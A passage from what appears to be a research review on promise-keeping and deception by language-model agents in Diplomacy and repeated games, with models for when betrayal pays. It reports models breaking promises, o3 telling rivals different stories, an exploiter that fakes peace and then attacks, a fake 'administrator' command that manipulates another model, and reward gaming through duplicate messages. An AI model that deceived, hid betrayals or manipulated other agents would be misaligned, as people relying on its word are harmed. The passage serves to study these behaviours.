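A model may also lose track of what it promised. The diary instructions tell the model that it will not see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders, so it must include the important points in its summary. The template for the order stage has a place for the current round's messages, so the models may have seen some of them again. Still, a model that negotiates with six powers for three rounds could overlook a promise it left out of its summary.

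A model that orders every unit to hold keeps all its promises of neutrality and breaks all its promises to attack or give support. In the researchers' tests of different prompts, described below, Mistral Small initially ordered its units to hold 59% of the time. Passive play could largely explain why it broke more than three quarters of its promises of support and joint attack but less than a third of its other promises.

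Broken promises of neutrality are harder to blame on incompetence. The program replaces an invalid order with a hold, and a unit that holds cannot invade anyone. To break such a promise, a model usually has to write a legal order that sends a unit where it promised not to or helps someone else attack. The model may have forgotten the promise, but an invalid order would not explain the breach. Kimi K2 broke 30% of these promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 10%, although the two had similar scores and so probably had similar opportunities to break them. This is better evidence of a difference in reliability than the overall rates are.

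### How to separate betrayal from incompetence

A control for ability would measure how often a model fails to keep a promise when it is trying to. The researchers could use their freeze-and-replay method, also called Critical State Analysis, to return to turns on which France promised support, instruct the model to keep the promise, and count how often it still fails. In their own experiments, they replayed a turn 30 to 120 times.

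Let *b* be the share of promises that a model breaks in normal play, and *f* the share it breaks when told to keep them. If the model deliberately breaks a share *w*, and fails at the usual rate when it tries to keep the rest, then

*b* = *w* + (1 − *w*)*f*, so *w* = (*b* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

For a model that breaks 70% of its promises of support, the answer depends heavily on *f*:

| Failure rate when trying to keep the promise | Share of promises broken by choice |
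|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 57% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 0% |

Nobody has published *f* for these models, so the same record could come from a model that often betrays its allies or from one that is loyal but bad at writing orders.

Researchers could separate deliberate betrayals from mistakes with almost no new work, because the diary prompt already has each model list the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". They could compare these entries with the orders. France made a mistake if it wrote that it would support England and then gave an invalid order, but it chose to break its word if it wrote that it would attack Belgium instead. Because the model writes the entry only after negotiating, the entry can't show whether it already planned to break a promise when it made it.

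*When Agents Lie* had models write down their plans before announcing anything, and its results show why such a record matters. When GPT-5.2 broke its word in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, it had nearly always written beforehand that it would, but in a game where someone has to volunteer to take a loss for the group, it had planned only 4.5% of its breaches. A high rate of broken promises also doesn't show that anyone was harmed. In the restaurant game, five copies of Llama 4 Maverick broke their word 98% of the time, announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. Because they shared the bill, they all did better than if they had kept their word.

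Replaying the turn without the promise, as in the test proposed for Claude Opus 4, would show whether the promise affected the orders. If France stays out of Belgium 80% of the time with or without the promise, France's neighbor could have predicted its moves equally well from the board alone.

The judges need a control too. The researchers had three copies of GPT-4o, with different settings for randomness, judge the same 50 messages. The copies agreed 84% of the time, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that chance would produce:

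κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

These figures imply that the judges would agree 68% of the time by chance, so they achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance. All three judges were the same model, so they could also make the same mistake, such as treating every suggestion as a promise.

Comparing a language model's labels with people's is a stronger check. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, had three experts label the tactics in 128 messages before using a language model to label thousands of games. Adding instructions and examples to the prompt considerably improved the models' agreement with the experts, and the choice of model mattered less. The promise tracker's results may also depend on the wording of its prompts.

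### Why the rates say nothing about CICERO

CICERO broke commitments in under 1% of all its messages to people, while the figures for the language models are shares of their promises. The gap between these figures therefore doesn't mean that CICERO was about fifty times as reliable as Kimi K2.

The rates for CICERO and the language models would not be comparable even with the same denominator, because the detector used on CICERO did not count the vague alliances and conditional offers that GPT-4o counts. CICERO also played against people, in games that lasted about seven game years, compared with up to 25 for the language models. To compare the systems, researchers would have to run one tracker on both sets of games or, better, have the models play against the same opponents.

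### How o3 stayed on good terms with its rivals

Players usually come to see a power as a threat as it grows. The researchers compared how opponents rated each model at a given army size, and found that o3 kept good relationships even though it typically became large. Kimi K2, the second-best model, was much less popular.

The researchers suspected that o3's friendships lowered its score by making it less likely to take its allies' territory, so they repeated the benchmark without negotiation. o3 and Kimi K2 again played France in separate games against the small models. o3's average score was 3.1 points higher than Kimi K2's without negotiation (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points higher with negotiation (p = 0.79).

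This is weak support for the explanation. The gap grew by 2.45 points, but the standard error of that change, inferred from the p-values, is about 2.8, so the change could easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, negotiation may have helped Kimi K2 instead of restraining o3. Kimi K2 used threats to win concessions from weaker models, as it did with Italy, and it could not make threats without negotiation. The researchers report only the gaps, not whether o3's own score rose without negotiation.

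The good ratings also don't show that o3 was honest, since it was not one of the four models whose promises the researchers tracked. In the streamed games, o3 was known for telling different players different stories. The ratings came from copies of Devstral-Small, which may be easier to mislead than a stronger model.

One exchange with Kimi K2 shows how much o3 could gain by talking. o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople from Kimi K2, playing Turkey, in return for a ceasefire. Kimi K2 gave it up even though it could still have defended itself, and o3 then moved on Ankara as well. Near the end, o3 asked Kimi K2 to disband a fleet in Syria, promising that Turkey would be credited with "an honourable exit" and left alone in future games. Kimi K2 accepted and volunteered information about Italy. o3 had no obvious way to keep a promise about future games, and no order in this game could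 have shown whether the promise was sincere.

### Lies and apologies against reasons

The researchers also tested which kinds of message improve a relationship. They set up a position in 1920 where every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over in a single turn of negotiation. They assigned it one of six methods: reasoning, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake command. DeepSeek's R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini each tried every method 20 times, always against Mistral Small.

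A method succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. Lies and apologies did markedly better than reasoning or the two appeals, which had little success. The fake command, which claimed to come from an administrator and ordered the recipient to answer "Yes, my liege", succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lies. It improved ratings by more than twice as much as the best ordinary method, and it was the only method that significantly improved GPT-4.1-mini's relationships.

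The experiment measured how Mistral Small rated Turkey, not whether the model stopped attacking, so the 11% figure isn't evidence that lying wins games. A power can call Turkey "unfriendly" rather than "enemy" and still give the same orders. The experiment also tested only one recipient, a small model. A stronger model might see through the lies or find good reasons more convincing.

The experiment also doesn't really compare honesty with dishonesty. A model that apologizes because its instructions tell it to may not regret anything, so even a "sincere" apology can be false. The methods also differed in what Turkey could offer. If six powers are about to divide its territory, Turkey may have few true reasons to give them, but if it can lie, it can invent a much better one, such as a secret attack by one of their allies.

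In human games, apologies had no similar advantage over reasons. Li and colleagues correlated eight tactics with how many supply centers players gained each year. Apologies and reasoning each had a correlation of 0.18 with gains. Discussing specific moves had the highest correlation, at 0.24, followed by building rapport at 0.20. The tactics may not have caused the gains, since players who wrote more also used more of every tactic, and players in strong positions may have more to discuss.

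### Prompts that turned a passive player into a winner

The models often left their units where they were, so the researchers wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts. The first told models to support their own attacks before those of their allies. The second warned that nearly every hold order wastes a turn. The third claimed that holding gives a "0% WIN RATE" and compared the models' units to conquistadors.

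| Prompt | Share of Mistral Small's orders that were holds |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% |
| First revision | 45.8% |
| Second revision | 40.8% |
| Third revision | 24.1% |

Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France with the third revision, compared with three out of ten before. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Mistral Small's support orders also succeeded more often.

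The researchers report no promise-keeping rates for the different prompts, but the rates probably differ. A model that moves more often has more chances to break a promise of neutrality. Better support orders should help it keep promises of support, but an instruction to put its own attacks first could make those promises harder to keep. Its overall rate of broken promises could rise or fall even if its attitude to promises stayed the same.

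Even the benchmark's simpler prompts push each model to win. They tell it to "expand aggressively" and say that fewer than 18 supply centers is not enough. Asking a model whether it intends to fulfill its agreements also suggests that it may choose not to. The finding that Kimi K2 breaks half its promises therefore describes how it played France under these instructions and against these opponents. In *When Agents Lie*, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of broken promises ranged from 0% to 62% depending on the game, and GPT-5.2's ranged from 15% to 97%.

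People also behave differently under different instructions, and we still treat honesty as a real trait. But we don't usually call a salesperson honest if they tell the truth only until the manager sets a target. A fair test of a model would use several prompts that put more emphasis on winning without telling it to deceive anyone. If the model kept its promises about equally often under all of them, it would be reasonable to call it honest in Diplomacy. If it kept far fewer promises when told to play to win, its good record under a milder prompt would be weak evidence of how it behaves when lying would help it.

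A prompt that explicitly tells a model to lie tests obedience as well as honesty. Refusing may be a sign of honesty, but complying doesn't show that the model would lie without the instruction.

### Measurements since August 2025

The four models in the promise tracker all date from 2025. Researchers have since studied how models negotiate in Diplomacy, but none appear to have checked how often newer models keep their promises.

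Li and colleagues compared the style of small models with that of human players in 1,000 negotiations. The models used different tactics from people, offering less reassurance and sharing fewer personal thoughts. Training on messages from successful human players brought the models closer to the human style. The retrained models did not play full games, so it is unknown whether they would win more often or be more reliable allies. A model that learns to apologize and build rapport like a person could become more persuasive without keeping more of its promises.

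Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a model learns from its own games. They trained Qwen3-235B with the same Diplomacy harness and examined 6,400 game records from two training runs, only one of which improved the model's play. They used language models and a tool that automatically tags patterns in text to suggest how the model's behavior had changed.

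The clearest changes in the successful run were in style. The model increasingly wrote as Napoleon or an emperor, and gave more ultimatums. The automated summaries also suggested that it had become more deceptive, but a human test did not confirm this. Volunteers saw pairs of short excerpts and guessed which came from later in training. When told to look for growing deception, they chose correctly only 25% of the time, 23 percentage points less than without the hint. Another suggested change involved proposing pacts with powers the model secretly planned to attack, but telling an AI judge about this did not significantly improve its guesses either.

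Neither result shows that deception stayed the same. The excerpts were only about 250 tokens long, less than a page. To recognize a deceptive promise, a reader usually has to see both the promise and the plan or orders that contradict it, which may be far apart in the record. A better test would compare the diaries, messages and orders in the records across whole games.

Yan and colleagues also prompted an untrained Qwen3 model playing France with descriptions of ten behaviors found in their analysis, including coalition building and reciprocal exchange. Its average score rose 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006 with ten games per condition, but that value fits 20 games per condition. With ten, it would be about 0.06 if the published spreads are standard deviations. The result suggests that cooperative negotiation may help a model win, but the researchers did not measure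 whether the model kept its agreements.

The training rewards in this study gave the model no direct reason to keep its promises. It earned one point for each supply center it gained and lost one for each it lost, with smaller rewards for being ahead of its starting position and for sending messages. The model learned to send duplicate messages, which earned it 0.02 points each. Breaking a promise lowered its reward only if the other players responded in a way that made it lose territory.

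## Whether reputation rewards honesty or the appearance of honesty

Breaking a promise hurts an agent only if other players find out and respond. Their response depends on the agent's reputation, which is what they believe about its reliability, based on its record or on what others tell them. Reputation can therefore reward honesty, but it can also reward impression management, which means controlling those beliefs whether or not they are true. Most of the theory on this question concerns people.

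### Two views of what reputation favors

Sperber and Baumard (2012) argue in *Moral Reputation* that moral behavior may have evolved to secure a good reputation as a cooperator, and that the best way to secure one may be to have genuine moral motives. Someone who only fakes honesty must judge each time whether anyone will find out, and the harm from one mistake can exceed the gains from many successful lies. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that feelings such as guilt show in people's faces and voices and are hard to fake, so others are more willing to rely on someone who really dislikes cheating.

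The opposing view is that reputation rewards the appearance of honesty, because people can choose partners only by what they perceive. The evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses the term social selection for competition to attract good partners, which spreads the traits that attract them. Those traits can include real generosity, but also showy displays of it and skill at hiding selfish acts. The psychologist Daniel Batson's experiments on moral hypocrisy show that people can try to appear fair while acting selfishly. Batson let people assign a pleasant task to themselves or to someone else, and offered them a coin to flip. Many flipped it, but they still gave themselves the pleasant task far more than half the time.

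Sperber and Baumard partly accept both views. They add that reputation may matter too much for people to rely on their moral sense alone to protect it, so people have probably also evolved to care strongly about reputation itself.

Frank's argument applies poorly to agents that negotiate in text. CICERO's opponents had no face to read, and a language model can write an apology equally well whether or not it will change its behavior.

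### Saving up trust for one valuable lie

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modeled an adviser whose motives are uncertain and whose reliability can be judged only by their actions. A friendly adviser tells the truth. A hostile one also tells the truth at first, to gain trust, and lies once the stakes are high enough to justify losing it, so the two have the same record until that first lie. In Diplomacy, a hostile France could faithfully support England in three minor attacks, then falsely promise to protect Belgium once England has sent its other armies east.

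People use this tactic in the laboratory. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2021), Ettinger and Jehiel had people play a similar game for 20 periods. In each period, the sender saw whether a hidden value was 0 or 1 and reported a value to the receiver, who estimated the hidden value and then learned the truth. In the main version, a fifth of the senders were programs that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more when the receiver was wrong. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

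About a quarter of the time, the hostile senders told the truth for four periods and lied in the fifth. This earned them more than the other strategies people tried, because most receivers were not cautious in the key period if they had not yet seen a lie.

A calculation shows how a clean record could mislead them. The researchers had told receivers that human senders lie half the time on average. If a receiver assumes that this is true in every period, a human sender has only a 1/16 chance of telling the truth four times in a row. The probability that a sender with a clean record is human then falls from 80% to

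(0.8 × 1/16) / (0.8 × 1/16 + 0.2) = 20%,

and the receiver expects the fifth message to be false only 10% of the time. But if a quarter of the human senders are waiting for the fifth period, they make up 20% of all senders, as many as the honest programs. If few other people have a clean record by then, about half of the messages from senders with clean records are false. The receiver's mistake is to treat honesty as a fixed rate when it depends on the stakes. Anyone who relied on the Learned Deviator's record of keeping 99.8% of its contracts would make the same mistake.

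If receivers reasoned perfectly, they would be wary in the key fifth period, and more hostile senders would lie earlier. Ettinger and Jehiel calculate that only about 14% of hostile senders would then wait until the fifth period to lie in the main version. Waiting to lie is therefore most dangerous against partners who consider how often someone has lied but not when that person would gain most from lying.

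Concern for reputation can even make a well-meaning adviser lie. The economist Stephen Morris studied an adviser who wants the same outcome as the listener but doesn't want to seem biased. In Diplomacy, England may believe that Germany is about to attack France, but know that France suspects England of trying to start a war between them. England might play down the danger to keep France's trust for later. Morris found that if the adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information.

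### When a betrayal pays

A simple model shows how time and secrecy affect the decision to betray an ally. Let *g* be the gain from the betrayal, *q* the chance that others learn of it, *c* the value of their cooperation per turn, and *T* the number of turns left. If players who learn of the betrayal stop cooperating for the rest of the game, it pays when

*g* > *q* × *c* × *T*.

Suppose that *g* and *c* measure changes in the chance of winning, and that *c* is 0.01. The table gives the gain above which a betrayal pays:

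| Turns left | Others are certain to learn of it (*q* = 1) | Others probably won't (*q* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.006 |

If France could gain 0.05 by taking Belgium and exposure is certain, it does best to keep its word until fewer than five turns remain. If the chance of exposure is 0.2, it does best to attack at once, even with 20 turns left.

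Diplomacy players reveal all their orders, but their promises are usually private, so the others may not learn that someone broke one. Italy can see France attack Belgium without knowing that France had promised England to protect it. If England complains, France can deny the promise, and Italy has reason to doubt England because England needs help. In this model, *q* is the chance that the others hear of the broken promise and believe the report.

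An agent can therefore protect its reputation by lowering *q* instead of keeping its word. Lowering *q* from 1 to 0.2 reduces the expected loss from a betrayal by 0.16 with 20 turns left, but by only 0.024 with three turns left. When more turns remain, an agent has more reason to avoid an open betrayal, but also more reason to hide one.

Concealment is risky for an agent that misjudges its chance of exposure. With 20 turns left, suppose France betrays England for a gain of 0.05 because it thinks the chance of exposure, *q*, is 0.2. If it is right, it gains 0.01 on average after accounting for that risk. If exposure is certain, it loses 0.15. France must therefore be right in about 94% of such cases (0.15/0.16) to break even, and if it is less accurate, it would do better to always keep its word in them. This supports the view that real honesty is the safest way to seem honest. However, a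 more capable agent might judge its chances accurately enough to profit from exceptions, so greater skill could make an agent less honest if reputation is its only reason to be honest.

### Assumptions that change the result

The threshold falls toward zero because players know when the game will end. If the game instead ends with probability *p* after each turn, the expected number of further turns stays at (1 − *p*)/*p*, however long the game has lasted. With a 10% chance of ending, that is nine turns. Players then cannot wait for a known last turn to betray safely. Meta's games stopped at the end of 1908 and the language models' benchmark games at the end of 1925, which may have encouraged late betrayals if the players took those dates into account.

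The model also assumes that the others would otherwise have kept cooperating. Purely self-interested players who know which turn is last have no reason to cooperate on it. They therefore lose nothing by betraying someone on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that reputation can matter again if players are even slightly uncertain about what the others want. If England thinks France might value keeping promises in itself, France has a reason to keep them even if it is purely self-interested. So faking honesty is worthwhile only if others believe that some players are really honest.

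In the model, a betrayer loses only future cooperation. A betrayer loses more than this when other players retaliate, as DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents did, and less when they soon forgive.

The largest omission is that the player places no value on honesty itself. If it does, a betrayal has to satisfy

*g* > *q* × *c* × *T* + *h*,

where *h* is the value it places on keeping its word. Unlike the cost to its reputation, *h* doesn't shrink when the game is nearly over or when nobody will find out. An agent that cares about honesty and one that cares only about its reputation may therefore behave identically for most of a game. To tell them apart, researchers need situations in which *q* or *T* is close to zero and the agent still has something to gain by breaking its word.

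### Lies that nobody can prove

An experiment with 579 people tested directly whether reputation reduces lying or only changes the kind of lies people tell (Tergiman and Villeval, 2019, *The Way People Lie in Markets*). A project manager saw three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and told an investor how many stars there were. If the investor put in money, one card drawn at random decided whether the investment succeeded. Both then saw that card, which exposed some lies but not others:

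| Stars the manager saw | Stars the manager announced | Chance that the card exposes the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 0 or 1 | 2 | 0% |

A claim of two stars is always deniable, because it fits either a star or a blank card.

Over 92% of participants lied at least once. When managers met a new investor at random each period, up to 97% of those who lied told lies that the card could expose. When managers kept the same investor, who often stopped investing after catching a lie, they no longer told lies that were certain or likely to be exposed, and they told fewer lies with a 33% chance of exposure. But there was no discernible change in deniable lies. Tergiman and Villeval conclude that reputation led managers to hide their lies better rather than to be more honest. They found the same result in a version of the experiment without a fixed end.

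When two managers competed for the same investor's money over many periods, they lied at least as often as without competition. Investors still earned more, because they could punish a liar by choosing the other manager. Diplomacy players can similarly replace one ally with another, which helps them limit their losses but may not make anyone more truthful.

In Diplomacy, a false promise by France to support England into Ruhr is like announcing three stars when the truth is zero, because the orders will show England that France broke it. A vague assurance of friendship, a misleading truth or a claim to have mistyped an order is more like announcing two. If reputation affects Diplomacy players as it affected these managers, they will break fewer specific promises but keep deceiving each other in other ways. Most studies of AI agents in Diplomacy count broken commitments, so they could show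 an improvement in honesty when the agents had only changed how they deceive.

Concern for credibility can still lead to real restraint. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) found that leaders who advised followers on a joint investment sometimes protected their credibility by holding back advice that might have earned them a profit. Followers can benefit from such restraint whatever the leader's motive.

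### Anonymous players and known ones

When players keep their names from one game to the next, a betrayal can also cost them cooperation in later games. Let *q*₁ be the chance that opponents in the current game learn of it, with *T*₁ turns left, and *q*₂ the chance that opponents in the next game know of it, with *T*₂ turns to play. A betrayal then pays when

*g* > *c*(*q*₁*T*₁ + *q*₂*T*₂).

Suppose France has three turns left, is certain to be exposed, and has a 50% chance of meeting informed opponents in a 20-turn game afterward. The threshold then rises from 0.03 to 0.13. In the league where CICERO played, hidden usernames kept *q*₂ at about zero.

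CICERO's planning also did not account for how a betrayal would damage its reputation within a game. Brown and colleagues suggest that considering long-term relationships might let CICERO use dialogue "more strategically", which could mean being more reliable or choosing better moments to mislead.

People were more willing to lie to CICERO than to other people, which Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute to a belief that it doesn't hold grudges. This is indirect evidence that reputation matters, because in the threshold model, lying to a partner that doesn't hold grudges doesn't hurt the liar's reputation. But people may also feel less guilty about lying to a program, which corresponds to a lower *h*. The games did not separate these explanations.

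Apart from anecdotes and experienced players' advice, there is little evidence on how anonymity affects human Diplomacy players. No published study appears to compare how often the same people break promises in anonymous games and in games where everyone knows who they are. Comparing existing games would not be enough, because people who choose to play under their own names may be more honest to begin with, or may be playing with friends. Tergiman and Villeval avoided that problem by randomly assigning participants to fixed or changing partners, but their game was much simpler and had only one kind of promise.

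### Language models that see one another's records

In *When Agents Lie*, groups of five language models played the same game for ten rounds, writing a private plan before each announcement. After each round, every model saw all the announcements, actions and payoffs, so broken announcements were always visible within the group. Every model also gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5. Its next planning prompt included its scores and comments, such as a note that another model had announced one action and taken another.

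Under these conditions, some models quickly became more honest and others did not:

| Model and game | Announcements broken in the first round | Announcements broken later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, splitting a restaurant bill | 100% | 6% in the next round, then 12–28% |
| GPT-5.2, paying into a shared fund | 97–100% | 1% in the ninth round |
| Llama 4 Maverick, matching the group's lowest effort | 72% | 10% in the last round |
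| Claude Opus 4.6, sharing a fishery | 95% | 41% in the last round |
| GPT-5.2, splitting a restaurant bill | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| GPT-5.2, volunteering to take a loss | 10% | 33–38% from the fifth round |

A visible record was therefore not enough to make models honest in every game, and it may not have caused the improvements either. The study did not test repeated play in which models couldn't see past announcements, so the models may have learned which announcements worked without responding to how announcements affected their reputations. The researchers also caution that the changes could reflect simple habits triggered by the prompt.

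In the restaurant game, groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 became more honest without cooperating. Each diner gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. In the first round, both models announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced the expensive meal, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0. But they kept ordering it, and each earned 2.00 per round instead of the 3.00 they could have earned by cooperating. A Diplomacy player who announces every attack in advance may also earn a reputation for honesty and still be a poor ally.

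Llama fared much worse in mixed groups. It tended to order the cheap meal when the others said they would, while they ordered the expensive one. A single Llama agent earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. These gaps lasted for all ten rounds, although Llama saw the same records as everyone else. A reputation system can't protect an agent that sees others break their word and still acts on their next promise. Llama's results got worse when it announced last, after hearing the others.

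The models did not generally break more promises in the last round, when exposure carries no penalty under the threshold model. The standard text of the planning prompt doesn't mention the number of rounds, so the models may not have known which round was last. The groups also stayed the same throughout. In *CoopEval*, the earlier comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, repeated play was less effective when partners changed.

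### Relationships that may end at any moment

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against simple programs, and varied how long matches were likely to last. Two players who cooperate earn three points each, and two who defect earn one each. If only one defects, that player earns five and the other earns nothing. After each round, the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending, and the models knew which. No match could last more than 30 rounds.

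The threshold model makes a clear prediction here. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains 5 − 3 = 2 points at once. If the partner then defects for the rest of the match, it costs 3 − 1 = 2 points in each further round. Ignoring the 30-round limit, defection pays when

2 > 2(1 − *p*)/*p*,

which is true when *p* is above 50%. A player who cooperates only for the sake of later rounds should therefore do so at 10% and 25% but not at 75%.

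| Chance of ending after each round | Expected further rounds | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 3 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the threshold model predicts. Someone who saw only its longer matches would have found it a fairly reliable partner, with little sign that its cooperation depended on the future. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more when the future hardly mattered. It may have tended to cooperate regardless of the consequences, or it may not have understood what a 75% chance of ending implied.

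In these tournaments, strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. With a 75% chance of ending, Gemini grew from two of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out. Their average scores per move were close, at 2.21 and 2.17, so a small advantage was enough to replace a loyal agent with an exploitative one. But the players could not choose their partners, so the result doesn't test Nesse's idea that people compete to be attractive partners.

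The experiment has other limits. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now well behind the best. The models could not exchange messages, so they could not make or break promises. They also had no memory of earlier matches, so a model's reputation could not carry over to a new partner.

### Peace without a reputation

Agents can also become more peaceful because conquest is less rewarding, even if reputation works as before. In *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues changed the scoring of Diplomacy so that all seven players could gain from peace. Each year, a player earns points equal to its supply centers minus its units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

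Language models took far fewer centers from one another under these rules than in standard Diplomacy. In the threshold model, the new scoring lowers *g* because capturing a center requires units that reduce the player's score every year. It raises *c* because peaceful neighbors let a player disarm. So a player could behave better without becoming more honest or caring more about its reputation. The researchers counted captured centers as a measure of peace, but did not count broken promises. They also gave the models different instructions for the two games.

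The agents were easy to exploit, and a single exploiter could profit. Mukobi and colleagues built one that behaved like the ordinary GPT-4 agent until the other players had ten or fewer units between them or three years had passed. It then attacked, using a network that Anthony and colleagues had trained for no-press Diplomacy. Once it held more than ten centers, or two years remained, it disarmed again to collect points.

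This is close to Sobel's hostile adviser, who behaves well until he has enough to gain by betraying the trust he has built. The exploiter did not need to hide its attack, because the language models often kept disarming beside an aggressive neighbor and went on attributing peaceful motives to it long after the attack began. These models date from 2023, and current ones may be less trusting. But the case shows that a bad record harms an agent only if others draw the right conclusion from it.

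Mukobi and colleagues also proved a result about timing that corrects the simple threshold model. In a simplified game with at least six players, everyone agrees to disarm at the end of a particular year. Whichever year they choose, no player can gain by breaking the agreement unless exactly two years remain. A cheat can then seize enough undefended centers to profit before the others have time to retaliate. The others can punish a cheat if more time remains, and with only one year left the cheat presumably has too little time to take enough centers. The best moment for a betrayal may therefore come shortly before the end, while there is still time to benefit from it.

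### The experiment that nobody has run

No published Diplomacy experiment appears to have tested how reputation across games affects honesty. The results for CICERO, o3 and DeepMind's agents all concern trust within single games.

To fill this gap, researchers could have the same agents play a series of games, with the number of games announced in advance. Some groups would play under new names each time. Others would keep their names and see a record of everyone's broken commitments. If the instructions, scoring and opponents were otherwise the same, the two kinds of motive should produce different results:

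| Behavior | Agent that values keeping its word | Agent that values only its reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Broken commitments under new names | Rare | More common, especially late in each game |
| Broken commitments with a visible record | Rare | Rare until late in the final game |
| Deception that leaves no broken commitment | Depends on whether it also objects to misleading others | At least as common with a visible record as without one |

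Automatically comparing promises with orders is not enough for the last row. Researchers would also need to record each agent's plans before it writes a message, and have experts check whether its true or vague statements were likely to mislead the recipient. They would have to include positions where an agent would clearly gain by breaking a promise, because an agent that never has a chance to profit from betrayal would look honest in every version of the experiment.
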